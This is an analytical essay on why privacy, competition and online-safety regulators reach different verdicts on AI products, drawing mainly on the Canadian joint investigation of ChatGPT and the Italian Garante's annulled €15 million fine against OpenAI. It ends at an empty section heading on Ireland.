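# Why regulators reach different verdicts on the same AI conduct

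## What it means for regulators to disagree about the same conduct

Several regulators usually have authority over any widely used AI product. A chatbot that launches worldwide is immediately subject to dozens of national privacy laws, and often to competition, consumer and online safety laws too. The officials who apply these laws frequently reach different results. On 6 May 2026, for example, four Canadian privacy authorities published a joint report on OpenAI's ChatGPT. All four found that OpenAI had broken the law when it trained the early versions. But according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Summary of joint investigation into OpenAI’s ChatGPT*, the federal commissioner classified the complaint as "conditionally resolved", the commissioners of British Columbia and Alberta classified it as "unresolved", and Quebec's authority gave different answers for different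 parts of it.

A verdict is whatever a regulator does about a company's conduct, whether that means declining to open a case, closing one, finding a breach, ordering a change, accepting the company's promises or imposing a fine. Doing nothing counts because it is also an outcome for the company. Regulators diverge when they reach different verdicts on the same conduct, and much of the difficulty is in deciding whether the conduct is the same.

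### When conduct is the same

Two regulators judge the same conduct when they examine the same company and the same practice over overlapping periods. EU law defines this more strictly, because courts there need a test that stops authorities from punishing a company twice for one offence. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Duplication of proceedings and penalties of a criminal nature in competition law* (2022), the test is whether the material facts are identical, meaning concrete circumstances that are "inextricably linked together".

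One of the two cases behind that ruling concerned bpost, the Belgian postal company. Belgium's postal regulator fined bpost €2.3 million in July 2011 because it considered a rebate scheme discriminatory. In December 2012 the Belgian competition authority fined the company almost €37.4 million, treating the same scheme as an abuse of its market position. The Brussels Court of Appeal later annulled the smaller fine, holding that the scheme did not discriminate, while bpost continued to contest the larger one. The Court of Justice accepted that two authorities may pursue a company over the same facts under different laws, provided that clear rules make the overlap predictable, the authorities coordinate and act close together in time, and the combined penalties fit the seriousness of the offence.

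The other case involved two German sugar producers and a telephone call about the Austrian market. The German competition authority had already referred to the call in a decision that fined one of them, Südzucker, €195.5 million. The Court held that Austria's authority could still bring proceedings, provided the German decision did not already rest on effects in Austria. One conversation can therefore legally be two offences, one for each territory. The looser definition works better for comparing regulators, because an AI product has effects in every country where people use it and national authorities judge those local effects.

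Even the looser definition fails when a company changes its product between two decisions. The Canadian authorities judged only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the language models behind ChatGPT when their inquiry began. OpenAI retired those models in July 2024 and April 2025 and trained their successors with a tool that masks names, phone numbers and similar details, as the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) records. An authority that examined only the newer models would be judging a different way of training, so a milder verdict from it would not be divergence.

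One scandal can also involve several practices. In January 2026, regulators in many countries were dealing with sexualised images of real people that users had produced with Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into the social network X. The journalist Jahangir (2026) compared their responses in *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, was asking whether X had met its duties to keep illegal content from spreading. Canada's federal privacy commissioner was asking whether X and xAI had valid consent to use people's personal data. If one had found a breach and the other had not, the two results would have been compatible because they concerned different practices.

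Comparing regulators at different stages of their work causes a similar error. In January the Canadian privacy commissioner widened an existing inquiry to cover Grok deepfakes. By June he had concluded that they broke federal law, according to The Canadian Press' *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law* (2026). Someone who compared him in February with the governments that had already blocked Grok could have mistaken his unfinished inquiry for leniency.

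### Where verdicts part

Regulators can diverge at four stages. At the opening stage, Ofcom began a formal investigation of X on 12 January 2026, while Australia's eSafety Commissioner had by 26 January only asked the company for more information. At the finding stage, three of the Canadian authorities found that OpenAI had breached its duty to be open about its training data, while Quebec's made no finding because its statute differs on that point. At the remedy stage, Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, while Brazilian authorities gave xAI 30 days to stop the images. On appeal, a court can overturn the verdict. In March 2026 the civil court in Rome annulled a €15 million fine that Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, had imposed on OpenAI (Tribunale di Roma, 2026).

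When regulators diverge at an early stage, that hides whether they would also have diverged later. If a regulator never opens a case, no one learns whether it would have found a breach. Two regulators that seem to differ over fines may actually have differed over whether to investigate.

### The regulators and their powers

Data protection authorities enforce privacy law. They check whether a company had a lawful reason to collect information about people, told them about it, and let them see, correct or delete it. In the EU they apply the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in effect since May 2018; the United Kingdom keeps its own version. Under the GDPR's *Section 2 Competence, tasks and powers*, every authority can issue a warning or reprimand, order a company to change a practice, or ban it from processing data, temporarily or permanently. An authority may add a fine to any of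 these measures or impose one alone. It may also go to court. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes how the Irish authority asked the High Court in August 2024 to stop X from training Grok on EU users' public posts.

Competition authorities look at market power. They review mergers and ask whether companies have agreed not to compete, or whether a dominant company is using its position to shut rivals out. *Council Regulation (EC) No 1/2003* (Council of the European Union, 2003) lets both the European Commission, the EU's executive, and national authorities order companies to stop breaking competition rules. The Commission may also require structural changes to a business if no change in behaviour would work as well. The Commission recently ordered Meta to restore rival AI assistants' free access to its messaging service, WhatsApp (EUbusiness,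 *Meta must restore access to WhatsApp to AI rivals, says EU*, 2026).

Consumer authorities deal with problems between sellers and buyers, such as misleading claims, unclear prices and subscriptions that are hard to cancel. In the EU, national bodies do this work. The Commission coordinates their larger joint actions but cannot enforce the rules itself, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). On 11 November 2026 the Commission proposed giving itself that power, with fines of up to 6 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to consider the proposal.

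Online safety regulators, the newest of the four, supervise platforms. In Britain and the EU, they mainly ask whether a platform assessed a service's risks before launch and took reasonable steps against illegal material. Some governments also block services, as Malaysia and Indonesia did with Grok.

| Power | What follows for the company | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend | It may refuse, and the regulator can publish the refusal | Canadian advice to OpenAI on privacy, 2026 | Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
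| Order | It must comply or face a penalty | Commission order to Meta on WhatsApp, 2026 | EUbusiness |
| Fine | It must pay, unless a court annuls the fine | Italian fine on OpenAI, 2024 | Tribunale di Roma |
| Block | People in the country lose access to the service | Malaysian block on Grok, 2026 | Jahangir |
| Go to court | A judge decides whether it must stop | Irish application against X, 2024 | Cross-Border Data Forum |

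Few regulators hold all five powers. Canada's federal privacy commissioner makes recommendations and must ask the Federal Court for a binding order, although a June 2026 bill would replace the current statute (Gittens, Promislow and colleagues, 2026, *Bill C-36 and Canadian Privacy Reform*). If one regulator fines and another recommends, the second may simply lack the power to fine. A fair comparison of remedies covers only the powers that both regulators have.

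### Who decides, and when

An EU data protection authority normally acts on its own territory. When a company handles data across borders, the GDPR makes the authority in the country of its main EU establishment the lead, and the company deals with that authority alone. Lawyers call this the one-stop shop. But if a case concerns people in only one country, that country's authority can offer to handle it, and the lead has three weeks to decide whether to take the case itself.

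A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, so every national authority may proceed against it. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek is in this position, and about a dozen European authorities are investigating it in parallel, according to *Establish, Then Escape?* (2026), a critique of the Rome judgment. The one-stop shop has drawn much criticism for slow handling and uneven national procedures. New EU rules will set common deadlines for cross-border cases that begin after 2 April 2027, according to the law firm Matheson.

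Under EU competition law, national authorities lose the power to apply EU rules to a case once the Commission opens proceedings. Any authority may also set aside a complaint because another is already dealing with the matter. An authority that declines to act may therefore be leaving the case to another authority rather than disagreeing about the law.

Interim measures are temporary orders that a regulator makes before deciding a case, to prevent harm that it could not undo later. Under EU competition law, the Commission must show urgency, a risk of "serious and irreparable damage to competition", and a breach that appears likely on a first examination. The WhatsApp order is an interim measure, which the Commission made while its investigation continued. The GDPR similarly lets any authority concerned, in exceptional circumstances, bypass the usual cooperation procedure and act on its own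 territory for up to three months. An interim order and a final decision require different amounts of proof, so a regulator that refuses an interim order may still find a breach in the end.

Commitments are promises that a regulator accepts, and usually makes binding, in place of a finding of breach. In an EU competition case, the company offers them after the European Commission has set out its concerns, and the Commission then closes the case without deciding whether the company broke the law. It can reopen the case if the facts change, if the company breaks its commitments or if the company supplied misleading information. It can also fine a company for breaching a commitment decision or an interim order. OpenAI also made promises to the Canadian authorities, including quarterly progress reports, but these were in addition to a finding of breach.

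Companies can ask a court to review most verdicts, and the court may suspend the measure during the review. In March 2025 a Rome court suspended OpenAI's €15 million fine on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. The meaning of a final judgment depends on its grounds. The Rome court later annulled the fine because the Garante should have passed the case to Ireland, and it did not rule on whether OpenAI had breached the GDPR. A Luxembourg court largely agreed that Amazon had broken the rules, but annulled its €746 million fine because the regulator had not properly assessed fault and proportionality.

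Litigation can also begin before a regulator reaches a verdict. In October 2026, OpenAI asked a court in British Columbia to review an order to hand over documents in an investigation connected with a mass shooting, according to The Canadian Press (*OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026).

### Four possible causes

Legal doctrine is the content of the law: what it covers, what it requires and what counts as a breach. If doctrine is the main cause of divergence, regulators who apply the same text to the same facts should agree, and those who apply different texts should disagree only where the texts differ. Differences in regulators' budgets or in public attention to a scandal should have little effect on their verdicts.

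A regulator's resources are its staff, budget and expertise relative to its caseload. Regulators short of resources are likely to differ from others mainly in opening fewer cases and taking years over the rest. They are also likely to accept commitments from companies more often, because these need less proof than a contested finding. In cases that reach a decision, regulators with more and fewer resources would probably mostly agree on whether there was a breach.

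Political salience, the amount of public and political attention on the conduct when the regulator decides, should affect when regulators act. Investigations and urgent measures should be more common in the weeks after heavy press coverage, and similar conduct that no journalist noticed should draw no action.

Procedural posture covers who may decide a case, who started it, whether the measure is urgent or final, and whether it is under appeal. If posture explains a disagreement, the result should change when the forum or stage changes, even though the facts and substantive rules stay the same. The one-stop shop is a rule of law, but it counts as posture rather than doctrine because it determines which authority decides and does not change what counts as a breach.

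### Comparing pairs of cases

There are too few AI cases to separate these causes statistically, but comparing a few well-chosen pairs can help. The two cases in each pair should be alike in all but one respect. If the verdicts differ, that respect is the likely cause; if they agree, it probably matters less than it seemed.

The Canadian report offers a close to ideal comparison for testing whether differences in law lead regulators to different verdicts. Four authorities jointly investigated one company and published their findings on the same date, but each applied a different statute. They attribute their different classifications to the statutes. That explanation deserves weight, but it is not proof, because citing a statute also lets an office avoid defending a choice. The offices also differ in staff and local politics, which could also explain some of the differences.

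Pairs can also compare how one regulator treated different companies. In June 2024 the Irish authority persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train AI models on adults' public posts. Two months later the same authority, under the same law, took X to the High Court over much the same practice. Such a pair is more useful for ruling out explanations than for confirming one. Neither the GDPR nor the authority's budget can easily explain the difference here. The cases may have been at different stages, since Meta was still planning its training and X was already using the posts. The two companies may also have responded differently when officials first approached them, which is a cause outside the four.

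The small number of cases also limits what can be concluded. Europe has produced only one final GDPR decision on the launch of ChatGPT, and the Rome court annulled it. Famous cases are over-represented, because regulators seldom publish their decisions to decline complaints and reporters seldom ask about them. This bias is the biggest problem for studying salience, because if every recorded case attracted public attention, there are no cases without it to compare them with.

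The causes also tend to occur together. A scandal can bring a regulator new money and a reason to use urgent powers, so salience, resources and posture can all change in the same month. ChatGPT's first years in Europe show how hard the causes are to separate. Authorities in Italy, Spain, Poland, France and several German states opened investigations in the spring of 2023, but by March 2026 only Italy's had issued a final decision. By then public attention had moved on, and OpenAI had gained an Irish establishment in February 2024, which may have drawn the other cases towards Dublin. Either change could explain why the other authorities had not issued decisions, as could overstretched staff. DeepSeek may offer a clearer test because it has no lead authority. If the parallel investigations into it also fade away, a transfer to Ireland cannot be the reason.

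## ChatGPT in Canada: one investigation, four outcomes

The Canadian inquiry into ChatGPT began with a complaint that OpenAI had collected, used and disclosed one person's information without consent. The federal privacy commissioner announced an investigation on 4 April 2023, according to Lifshitz, Hung and Crimi (2026) in *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*. The next month the federal office closed that complaint. The federal, Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta authorities then each opened a case under their own law and investigated jointly to pool expertise and avoid duplicate work.

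All four regulators worked from the same evidence, which included OpenAI's written submissions, interviews with its employees, and their own laboratory tests of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between November 2023 and May 2024. OpenAI refused to let them examine its systems, so they relied on the company for most of what they knew about training. They sent OpenAI a preliminary report with recommendations, and the company replied in September 2025. Their final reasoning appears in the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

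### What the four authorities found

The investigators examined seven issues: the purpose and extent of collection, consent, openness, accuracy, people's access to their information, retention, and accountability.

All four authorities accepted that building a chatbot is a legitimate purpose, but they found that OpenAI had collected too much data for it. The training text contained trillions of words, more than 99 per cent of them from public websites. OpenAI had removed adult sites, pirated material and, for GPT-4, some sites that compile people's personal details, but it had kept social media and sites aimed at children. The authorities concluded that the data must have included medical details, political beliefs and information about children.

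The authorities also agreed that people could not properly see, correct or delete what OpenAI held about them. ChatGPT's data export produced files that ordinary users could hardly read. If someone asked about the training data, OpenAI gave access only to information it could tie to that person, for instance through an email address. Otherwise it said only whether the name appeared. On accountability, they faulted OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT without finishing a retention policy or measuring how accurate ChatGPT was about people.

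Accuracy is the simplest example of how a statute can change a result. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-4 answered 70 to 80 per cent of questions correctly and GPT-3.5 scored 19 percentage points lower on average. None of the tests measured general accuracy about individuals. The federal and Alberta offices found a breach. British Columbia's accuracy rule is narrower, so its office found a breach only where someone used an answer to make a decision about a person or where OpenAI passed the information to another organisation. Quebec's rule applies only to information used in a decision about the person concerned. Quebec's authority saw no evidence that ChatGPT made such decisions and made no finding.

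In the table, "well-founded" means the authority found a breach, and "conditionally resolved" means the company's changes and promises will satisfy the authority if the company carries them out.

| Authority | Statute | Verdict | Can it issue binding orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal | Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act | Well-founded and conditionally resolved | No |
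| British Columbia | Personal Information Protection Act (British Columbia) | Well-founded and unresolved, because of consent | Yes |
| Alberta | Personal Information Protection Act (Alberta) | Well-founded and unresolved, because of consent | Yes |
| Quebec | Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector | Purposes, individual rights and accountability: well-founded and conditionally resolved. Consent and retention: well-founded and unresolved. Openness and accuracy: no finding | Yes |

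The summary by the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada lists only consent as unresolved in Quebec. The full text from the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta also lists retention. Quebec's authority objected that OpenAI keeps old training data as a scientific record without telling users this when it collects their information.

### Consent for information from the public web

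The main disagreement concerns scraping, the automated copying of web pages. Under federal law, an organisation needs consent but can infer it from the circumstances (implied consent). It generally needs people to agree explicitly (express consent) if the information is sensitive, if they would not reasonably expect the use, or if a meaningful risk of significant harm remains.

OpenAI argued that it had implied consent to use what people had posted openly. It pointed out that search engines have crawled the same pages for years and cited a 2025 Alberta judgment that people who post without privacy settings expect search engines to index their posts. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices all rejected this argument for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The data included sensitive information, and few people knew about such training when OpenAI trained these models. Some posts were decades old,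 and others were about people who had not written them and might not have known they existed.

The federal office differed from the two western provinces on whether OpenAI had since solved the problem. OpenAI had retired both models and used its masking tool in training their successors. OpenAI reported that, after some tuning on a public benchmark, the tool caught 98 to 99 per cent of personal details, with a false positive rate of 3 to 6 per cent. The federal office accepted that the tool greatly reduces the risk of sensitive information reaching a model. It added that people have become familiar with chatbots and are now more likely to expect companies to train them on public posts. Under federal law, sensitivity and reasonable expectations determine which kind of consent is enough, so the office concluded that OpenAI may now rely on implied consent. It acknowledged that future training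 data will probably still contain some details about private individuals, including from old posts and other people's posts.

The statutes of British Columbia and Alberta list the situations in which a person counts as having consented without saying so, though they do not use the term "implied consent". Apart from a rule about insurance and similar plans, there are two main situations. In the first, the person voluntarily gave the organisation the information for the purpose in question, and in British Columbia that purpose must also have been obvious to a reasonable person. In the second, the organisation told people what it intended to do and gave them a reasonable chance to refuse, and the use must also be reasonable given how sensitive the information is.

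Scraping fits neither route to consent. Someone who reviews a toaster on a shopping site gives the review to the site, for other shoppers, and OpenAI did not show that it had notified the people whose posts it copied. Masking changes neither fact. It also happens only after OpenAI has collected the raw text, which it keeps, and the provincial statutes require consent to collect information as well as to use it. The two offices said that shifting public expectations and lower risk could not establish consent under their laws.

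The federal, British Columbia and Alberta statutes exempt "publicly available" information from the consent requirement, but the regulations define that term narrowly, and social media posts generally fall outside it. Courts are now considering the definitions in cases brought by Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. The offices expect the judgments to affect which sources qualify, but they said a significant part of OpenAI's data would still need consent.

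Quebec's statute puts more weight on informing people. An organisation that collects information directly from someone must explain its purposes, its methods and the person's rights, and anyone who then provides the information consents to those purposes. An organisation that collects from a third party generally needs the person's consent. Quebec's authority decided that scraping is rarely direct collection, because most posts reach OpenAI through another company's website. It accepted that a website's terms could, in some cases, inform users well enough to cover AI training, but OpenAI could not document what those websites had told people or whether people had agreed.

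Under Quebec's decision, OpenAI can therefore comply by checking its sources and no longer using those that did not inform people properly. British Columbia and Alberta wrote that OpenAI "cannot obtain" consent for scraped data under their laws, but they declined to decide whether the newer models comply. The federal verdict rests on safeguards in those newer models, so the verdicts differ partly because the federal office ruled on them and the western provinces did not.

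Quebec also reached a different result on training with users' conversations. The other three offices held that OpenAI needed express consent for this and that a single notice was not enough. Quebec's authority initially shared the concern about the notice, but decided after OpenAI's reply that people with accounts or the mobile app had received enough information. It still found a breach for people who used the free website without an account, because the notice appeared only after their first message.

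But since 22 September 2023, Quebec law has also required technology products to use their most private settings by default. ChatGPT used conversations for training unless the user switched this off. OpenAI argued that the rule covers only disclosure to outsiders, not a company's internal use of information. The authority disagreed, relying partly on a cabinet memorandum from the bill's introduction, and recommended that OpenAI leave training off until a user turns it on.

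### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI disputed the findings but kept negotiating. The authorities acknowledged that OpenAI's commitments "vary in many respects" from what they had recommended. The dates below count from publication on 6 May 2026.

| Subject | What the authorities recommended | What OpenAI offered | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped data | Stop collecting from sources with much personal information, such as social media; train only on information with valid consent | The masking tool, already in use | None |
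| Sensitive information in chats | A permanent, conspicuous notice in ChatGPT | A notice before the first message on the website for people who are not signed in | 6 August 2026 |
| Training sources | A full explanation in plain language | A Canadian blog post, promoted in the media, and a longer help article | 6 May and 6 August 2026 |
| Accuracy | Tests of accuracy about people, clearer warnings and source links | Web search with source links and published accuracy tests, both already in place; a link from the blog post to an article on ChatGPT's reliability | 6 May 2026 |
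| Data exports | Files that the public can read, with a way to challenge them | Both | 6 November 2026 |
| Retention | A formal policy with time limits | A policy, already adopted, and a report on controls over retired datasets | 6 November 2026 |
| Public figures' children | No separate recommendation | A test of whether ChatGPT can refuse to give the names and birth dates of young relatives | 6 November 2026 |

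Every deadline in the table has now passed. OpenAI must keep reporting quarterly until it has met all the commitments. Outsiders can check the blog post, the notice and the export format, but must rely on the authorities to check the controls on retired datasets.

Only the three provincial authorities can order OpenAI to comply if it does not meet its commitments, and none issued an order in May. British Columbia and Alberta joined the shared recommendations and agreed to monitor the commitments. Quebec's authority made its own recommendations on consent, default settings and retention, and reserved the right to investigate further or issue orders. It is the only one of the four authorities that can impose fines itself, a power it gained in September 2023. It did not fine OpenAI, although Italy's authority had done so in 2024.

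### Did the statutes decide the outcome?

In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*, federal commissioner Dufresne (2026) repeated the authorities' explanation that their outcomes differ because their laws do. The findings mostly support him. Quebec's authority was milder than the others on account holders' conversations and accuracy but stricter on default settings, and each time it was applying a rule that differs from those in the other statutes. An authority that was simply harsher or friendlier towards OpenAI would probably have been consistently stricter or milder. British Columbia and Alberta reached the same result under similar provisions, though this is weaker evidence than it looks because they wrote their reasons together.

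The statutes do less to explain why the federal office was satisfied. Federal law does not specify when the public is familiar enough with a technology to expect it. The three offices had dismissed as "speculative" OpenAI's suggestion that people had learned about its practices from news coverage. They also doubted that people who posted openly expected AI training, even after ChatGPT's release. The federal office then accepted that attitudes have changed since, which may well be true, as far more people now use chatbots. But a stricter commissioner could have applied the same statute and held that the later popularity of chatbots did not mean that someone who wrote a forum post in 2009 had consented. The federal statute allowed either outcome, while those in British Columbia and Alberta left much less room for choice, and the federal commissioner chose the outcome that ended the dispute.

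His office had practical reasons to prefer that outcome. It cannot issue binding orders, so a company's promises are more useful to it than to a regulator that can. If it had left the complaint unresolved, it could have obtained an order only through the Federal Court, which can take years. Its case against Facebook went through that court in 2023 and the Federal Court of Appeal in 2024, and in May 2026 was still awaiting a Supreme Court judgment. The office also described its reading of the law as pragmatic and flexible, and said it had to weigh privacy against businesses' need to use information. British Columbia and Alberta said they too had been pragmatic, but that more specific statutes left them less latitude.

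Bargaining could explain why the federal regulator accepted less than the four had recommended. It does not easily explain the split, because the provincial authorities made the same recommendations and received the same offers. They could issue orders, though, which may have made it easier to refuse. Yet they have been almost as cautious. British Columbia and Alberta found that OpenAI lacked consent for most of its training data, but neither ordered it to stop collecting data or to delete any. They may be waiting for the Clearview judgments, or they may expect OpenAI to contest an order. In October it went to court over British Columbia's order for documents in a separate investigation.

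The four authorities therefore reached four different verdicts but, in May at least, treated OpenAI much the same. An order from Quebec or one of the western provinces would give those differences a practical effect on the company. A better test of the federal reasoning will come when another developer relies on implied consent for scraped data without having made OpenAI's promises. If the federal commissioner accepts implied consent there too, the promises probably mattered less than his reading of the statute.

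## ChatGPT in Europe: the Italian fine and the transfer to Ireland

Every national data protection authority in the EU applies the same law, the GDPR, to ChatGPT, but they have reached different verdicts. Italy's authority, the Garante, banned ChatGPT in 2023 and fined OpenAI in 2024. Several other authorities opened investigations but never published a decision. Ireland's authority now deals with OpenAI mainly through private discussions and recommendations. A major reason for these differences is that the power to decide the case moved to Ireland's authority while Italy's was still working on it.

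OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so it had no lead authority. The dates below come from the judgment of the Tribunale di Roma, the civil court in Rome, except the date of ChatGPT's return to Italy, which comes from Digital Policy Alert's *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
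| 20 March 2023 | A fault in ChatGPT exposes some users' data |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI founds a subsidiary in Ireland |
| 30 March 2023 | The Garante temporarily bans OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy |
| 11 April 2023 | The Garante suspends the ban and sets conditions |
| 28 April 2023 | ChatGPT returns to Italy |
| 26 January 2024 | The Garante formally charges OpenAI with breaches of the GDPR |
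| 15 February 2024 | Ireland recognises the subsidiary as OpenAI's EU establishment and becomes lead authority |
| 2 November 2024 | The Garante fines OpenAI €15 million and orders a media campaign |
| 21 March 2025 | The Rome court suspends the fine and confirms that OpenAI's appeal has suspended the campaign |
| 18 March 2026 | The Rome court annuls the whole decision |

### Why only Italy banned ChatGPT

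The fault let some users see the titles of other people's conversations, according to PPC Land (2026), a marketing news site. The Garante learned of it from press reports. Its president imposed the ban with immediate effect, as Chiara (2025) recounts, and OpenAI then closed ChatGPT to users in Italy.

Twelve days later the Garante suspended the ban in return for changes, including a proper privacy policy and checks on users' ages. OpenAI also had to run an information campaign in the main Italian media by 15 May 2023. Within weeks it had published a privacy notice, added an age check and given people a way to keep their data out of training, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum.

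Any other EU authority could have imposed the same ban that spring, because all of them had the same law and, with no lead authority in place, the same power over their own territory. Legal doctrine and procedural posture therefore do not explain why only the Garante went so far. The fault was also reported outside Italy, so political salience explains the difference only if the story was much bigger in Italy than elsewhere. The Garante may be more willing than its counterparts to use urgent powers. It has also banned DeepSeek, and that ban was still in force in March 2026.

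The other authorities mostly responded to complaints. The Polish authority opened its case after the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik complained that ChatGPT had invented biographical details. The French authority received at least five complaints. In April 2024 the privacy organisation noyb filed a complaint in Austria about inaccurate answers.

To coordinate these cases, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, set up a ChatGPT task force in April 2023 to exchange information and agree on a common approach, according to the law-firm summary Mondaq's *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*. The task force could not decide cases itself. In May 2024 it published the EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024), which contained only preliminary views because the national investigations were still open. The task force considered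 OpenAI's efforts to prevent false answers "not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", according to Silicon Republic's *ChatGPT still not meeting EU data accuracy standards, says EDPB* (2024). So on accuracy at least, the authorities had come close to agreeing that there was a breach, but they disagreed over what to do next.

### How the Garante divided the case

The Garante charged OpenAI ten months into its inquiry, only twenty days before Ireland became the lead authority. It sent Ireland the files on infringements it regarded as still continuing, and kept the files on those it regarded as complete before 15 February 2024.

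In the part of the case it kept, the Garante found five breaches. OpenAI had not notified the Garante of the March 2023 incident. OpenAI had also not identified a legal basis for training its models before it began processing personal data. Its privacy policy was inadequate, it had no system for checking users' ages, and it had not run the information campaign that the Garante ordered in April 2023. OpenAI disputed all five findings.

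Besides the fine, the Garante ordered a new six-month campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content that it would approve in advance. In its announcement of 20 December 2024, *Chatgpt, the italian data protection authority closes the preliminary investigation*, it said it had taken OpenAI's cooperative attitude into account when setting the fine.

### The rule on moving a case

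The GDPR does not specify what happens if a company gains a main establishment in the EU while an authority is already investigating it. In April 2019, the French and Swedish authorities asked the EDPB when an authority's power over a case becomes fixed. Their suggestions included the arrival of a complaint, the first contact with the company, the start of a formal decision-making procedure and the final decision.

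Under the EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), a company that creates a main or single establishment in the EU before a final decision benefits from the one-stop shop, and "every pending proceeding" moves to the authority of the country where that establishment is. The Board reasoned that a final decision is an easy cutoff to identify and that an authority can more easily enforce its decision against a company with an office on its territory.

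After a transfer, the first authority's work remains valid, and the new lead authority can use its evidence. The new lead must send its draft decision to the other authorities concerned, which can object. To discourage companies from shopping for a friendly regulator, the Board required them to prove that the establishment is real and lasting, so founding a company is not enough. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary already existed when the Garante imposed its ban, but Ireland did not recognise it as an establishment for another ten months or so.

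### Why the Rome court annulled the decision

Damiana Colla, the single judge who heard the case, treated the EDPB's opinion as an authoritative guide to the GDPR, though not as binding law. On that basis, she found that the Garante was entitled to open its formal procedure in January 2024, but should have transferred the case to Ireland on 15 February because it had not yet reached a final decision. The Garante no longer had the power to impose the fine when it did so almost nine months later.

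The Garante's main defence was that the transfer rule covers only infringements that are still going on. Under the EDPB's opinion, a "continuing" infringement is one act or omission that lasts over time, while a "continuous" one consists of several similar acts. The Garante contrasted both with completed infringements. The clearest example of a completed infringement is failing to report a data breach, because the GDPR normally allows 72 hours and the infringement is complete once they have passed.

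The Garante based this distinction on a paragraph in which the EDPB wrote that the questions put to it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". The judge replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". According to the same paragraph, the EDPB used the word because a company is more likely to change its establishment during a long infringement. The judge read this as a remark about which cases would be most common, not as a limit on the rule.

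She also had practical objections. People often disagree about whether an infringement is over, so the Garante's test would leave companies and regulators unsure which authority was in charge. A court would have to examine the infringement to find out whether the authority had the power to examine it. Different authorities could also end up with different parts of one case, as had happened here.

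The Garante also argued that the law in force when an infringement was complete should determine who could punish it. The judge answered that the facts had changed between 2022 and 2024, since OpenAI now had an establishment in the EU, but the law had not.

The exceptions to the one-stop shop, which cover purely local cases, urgent provisional measures and cases that the lead authority declines, did not help the Garante either. In future, Italy could still use the exception for urgent measures to temporarily ban an AI product from a company with an Irish establishment, but it could not then fine the company for the cross-border conduct.

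OpenAI had raised ten grounds of appeal. The judge accepted the first, on competence, and did not examine the other nine, so the court did not rule on whether OpenAI had committed any of the alleged breaches or whether €15 million was a proportionate fine. It ordered each side to bear its own costs because the legal questions were new.

The court has the better argument on the wording of the opinion, because the sentence that transfers pending cases has no exception for completed infringements. But the Garante's reading has some support in the task force's 2024 report. In a footnote, the task force wrote that pending proceedings "should be transferred" for infringements of a "continuing or continuous nature", the same category that the Garante sent to Ireland. The footnote does not settle what should happen to completed infringements.

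### The authorities that passed their files on

The judge found support for her conclusion in what other authorities had done. Some had opened proceedings against OpenAI over the same conduct. When Ireland became the lead authority, they gave up the case and sent Ireland everything they had gathered. The judgment refers to documents in OpenAI's file but does not name the authorities.

This is only modest evidence about the law. An authority may transfer a difficult case because it believes it must, or because it doesn't want the work. Some authorities may also have continued investigating after February 2024, since the task force still counted national investigations as ongoing in May. Shortly after the Garante announced its fine, an official from another EU authority said on a call that its own decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published very soon. According to the Cross-Border Data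 Forum, nothing had appeared by March 2026.

The one-stop shop can therefore explain why most investigations ended without a decision, but not why none ended before it applied. The authorities that started in the spring of 2023 had about ten months in which no other authority could take over their cases. Italy needed all of that time to reach formal charges, even though it had begun with a ban and the company was negotiating to return to the country. The others may have been slower still or preferred to wait for the task force.

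### Whether anyone can still judge the launch

In *Establish, Then Escape?*, legal commentators Theodore Christakis and Giulio Monga argue that the judgment may have left the launch of ChatGPT without any competent regulator. They argue that a lead authority's power depends on the company having an establishment in its country. OpenAI had none in Ireland at the time of its conduct in 2022 and early 2023, so it is doubtful whether Ireland can punish that conduct. The data breach is their hardest case, because the deadline for reporting it passed on 23 March 2023, one day before OpenAI founded the Irish company.

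The EDPB's opinion gives reasons to doubt that there is a gap. The Board chose its cut-off partly to avoid a situation in which no authority considers itself the lead. It also wanted the new lead to use the evidence that the first authority had collected, which would make little sense if the new lead could not decide the same case. But the opinion does not directly address completed conduct, and it does not bind courts. Christakis and Monga suggest that the question may have to go to the Court of Justice of the European Union. Until Ireland tries to rule on the launch period and OpenAI challenges it, the gap remains a possibility.

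The judgment also gives companies a reason to time the opening of a European office. If DeepSeek opened a genuine office just before an authority investigating it imposed a fine, the same reasoning would move every unfinished case to that office's country. The requirement of a real establishment would rule out a sham office, but not a genuine one whose date and country the company chose to suit itself. The Rome court made no finding that OpenAI had done this.

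It is unclear whether Italy has appealed. In June 2026 the Garante could still take the case to the Court of Cassation, Italy's supreme court, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026). The Garante's web page for its decision, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), now contains only a notice that it has "temporarily removed" the text because of the judgment. The word "temporarily" suggests that the Garante did not consider the matter closed when it posted the notice.

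### What Ireland has done

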